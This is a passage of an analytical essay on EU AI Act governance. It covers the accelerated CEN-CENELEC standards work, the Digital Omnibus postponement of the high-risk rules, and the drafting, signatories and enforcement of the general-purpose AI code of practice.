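In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC sided with the critics who wanted the standards finished faster. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out two main measures meant to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. First, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Second, if the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without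 the usual formal vote and leave the comments for the next version.

The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The boards replied that the working groups would still see each draft and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. Their reply addresses the worry about secrecy better than the one about quality. If useful comments have to wait for the next version, companies may gain legal protection by following a text that its drafters already intend to correct.

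The committee afterwards adopted a calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), and two months later ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reported that work had accelerated significantly. But the boards' target was already later than August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to apply. Even if everything had gone to plan, companies would have had to manage without most of the standards or the rules would have had to be delayed.

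### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital rules. The high-risk rules would apply to systems such as hiring tools six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, twelve months after. They would apply by December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, even if the standards were not ready.

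The European Parliament and the member states kept the two final dates but dropped the link to the standards. This was an improvement, because under the Commission's version a company that disliked the rules would have gained time whenever the drafting slowed, and its own employees might have been among the drafters. With fixed dates, late standards mainly hurt the companies that need them.

The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

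| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling users about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on sale, otherwise unchanged |
| High-risk systems such as hiring tools | August 2026 | December 2027 |
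| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

The delay will affect some systems for much longer than 16 months. The high-risk rules generally don't cover a system that was on the market before they start to apply, unless its maker significantly changes the design. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that this exemption also covers further units of the same model. A company could start selling a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without meeting the new requirements.

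In the meantime, anyone such a tool treats unfairly can rely on data protection and discrimination law. The AI Act's older bans also apply, including those against manipulative systems and against scoring people unfairly in ways that threaten their rights. None of these rules requires the company to test its system for bias before selling it, which the high-risk rules were meant to do.

### Did the missing standards postpone the law?

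In the preamble to the amending law, the legislators twice cited the missing standards as a reason for the change. They also blamed member states that had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. The legislators were therefore citing the critics' complaint, which is better evidence of influence than most critics of AI institutions have.

But many companies wanted a delay anyway. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the act's main duties. The Commission refused at once, then proposed a delay of similar length four months later. By then Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on Europe's weak competitiveness had shaped the Commission's programme, had called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The US government was also pressing the EU to loosen its digital laws.

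The EU didn't postpone the rules for general-purpose models, although they faced many of the same opponents as the rules it did postpone. The code of practice was ready, so nobody could argue that companies lacked guidance. This suggests that the missing standards contributed to the postponement of the other rules. However, the duties for general-purpose models had also already begun, which would have made them harder to suspend.

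Probably the political wish for simpler rules made some delay likely, and the missing standards made the delay easy to justify, even to legislators who supported the act. The lateness of the standards mattered more than complaints about it, since the Commission sat in on the committee's meetings and could see that the work was late. The campaigners who objected to industry's influence wanted stronger standards and had not asked for a delay, but for now no high-risk rules are in force.

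### A code written in public

For general-purpose models, Article 56 of the AI Act instead required the Commission's AI Office to have a code of practice drawn up to explain how developers could meet their duties. The office appointed and publicly named independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Nuria Oliver and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. They released three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and participants could criticise each one before the next. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025).

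Corporate Europe Observatory considered this process at least as friendly to industry as the work on standards, because developers had their own workshops with the drafters, which other participants could not attend. But outsiders could compare successive drafts, which they could not easily do with the early drafts of a standard.

The treatment of discrimination is a good example. The chapter on safety and security requires developers of the most capable models to assess "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among these risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The second draft limited it to illegal discrimination. Companies had been complaining that the code went beyond the act, and in March 2025 the third draft moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers could choose whether to consider.

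Civil society groups and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act protested that the drafters were narrowing a law that explicitly protects fundamental rights. The final version, published on 10 July 2025, did not restore discrimination to the list of risks that every developer of such a model must assess, which now had four entries. But it also requires developers to look for other systemic risks, and names threats to fundamental rights among those they must consider. The critics regained part of what they had lost, though developers have more freedom to decide that a risk of discrimination isn't serious enough to count.

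The final code also requires outside evaluators to test the most capable models. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The code goes further than the White House pledges of 2023, which called for outside testing but set no conditions for skipping it.

### Who signed, and what happens to those who didn't

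On 1 August 2025 the Commission published a list of about two dozen companies that had signed the code of practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

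A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the law. Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate, because the Commission focuses on whether a signatory follows the code. A company that leaves out a chapter loses this benefit for that chapter's duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The code does not give the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, so a signatory has less protection than a company that follows EN 18286.

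For the first year, the AI Office could not fine anyone under these rules. According to the law firm Bristows, it promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

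The AI Office therefore has a legal right to the access that Britain's AI Security Institute still has to request. It is less certain that the office can use that power well. Britain's institute has spent three years building a team of testers, while the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and can consult a panel of 60 independent experts, which first met only this summer. The office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This could help with problems that a company's published documents don't reveal.

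Criticism of the code has continued. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into whether the code and the Commission's guidelines were consistent with the act, including on reporting models' energy use. The companies' duties stayed in force during the inquiry. She closed it in October and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026)).

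### Why the code held together

The code and the standards both had a deadline and a law behind them, so these can't fully explain why their outcomes differed. The deadline and the law did help the code, though. The duties for general-purpose models would begin in August 2025 with or without it, so a developer that blocked agreement would have had the same duties and less guidance.

The bigger difference was that the code's drafters could settle disputes themselves. They were named individuals who could listen to a thousand people, decide on a text and take the blame for it. JTC 21 needed consensus among experts and then the support of national bodies, so a determined minority could delay the work for months. In October 2025, the boards copied part of the code's method by giving six late drafts to a small group. But they did this two and a half years into the work, when members expected a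 different procedure, and they didn't publicly name the new drafters.

The Commission also had a more believable alternative to the code, because the act allowed it to impose common rules on general-purpose models itself if the drafters failed. It had a similar power to write "common specifications" in place of missing standards, but told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to use that power. Some academics want the Commission to take more control from the start. University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes their proposal for a "twin track", in which the Commission would preside over the drafting of standards for digital laws and leave ordinary technical standards to the existing bodies.

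But the code's drafters had an easier job. They were writing for a small number of developers, many of which already had safety frameworks, and could leave much of the detail to each company. JTC 21 has to write requirements precise enough for an assessor to check, for products as different as exam software and medical devices. Its standards also give companies stronger legal protection than the code does, so participants have more reason to dispute the wording. A few named experts might have finished the standards sooner, but they would have needed far more technical help than the code's drafters did, and companies would have had a stronger reason to challenge the result.
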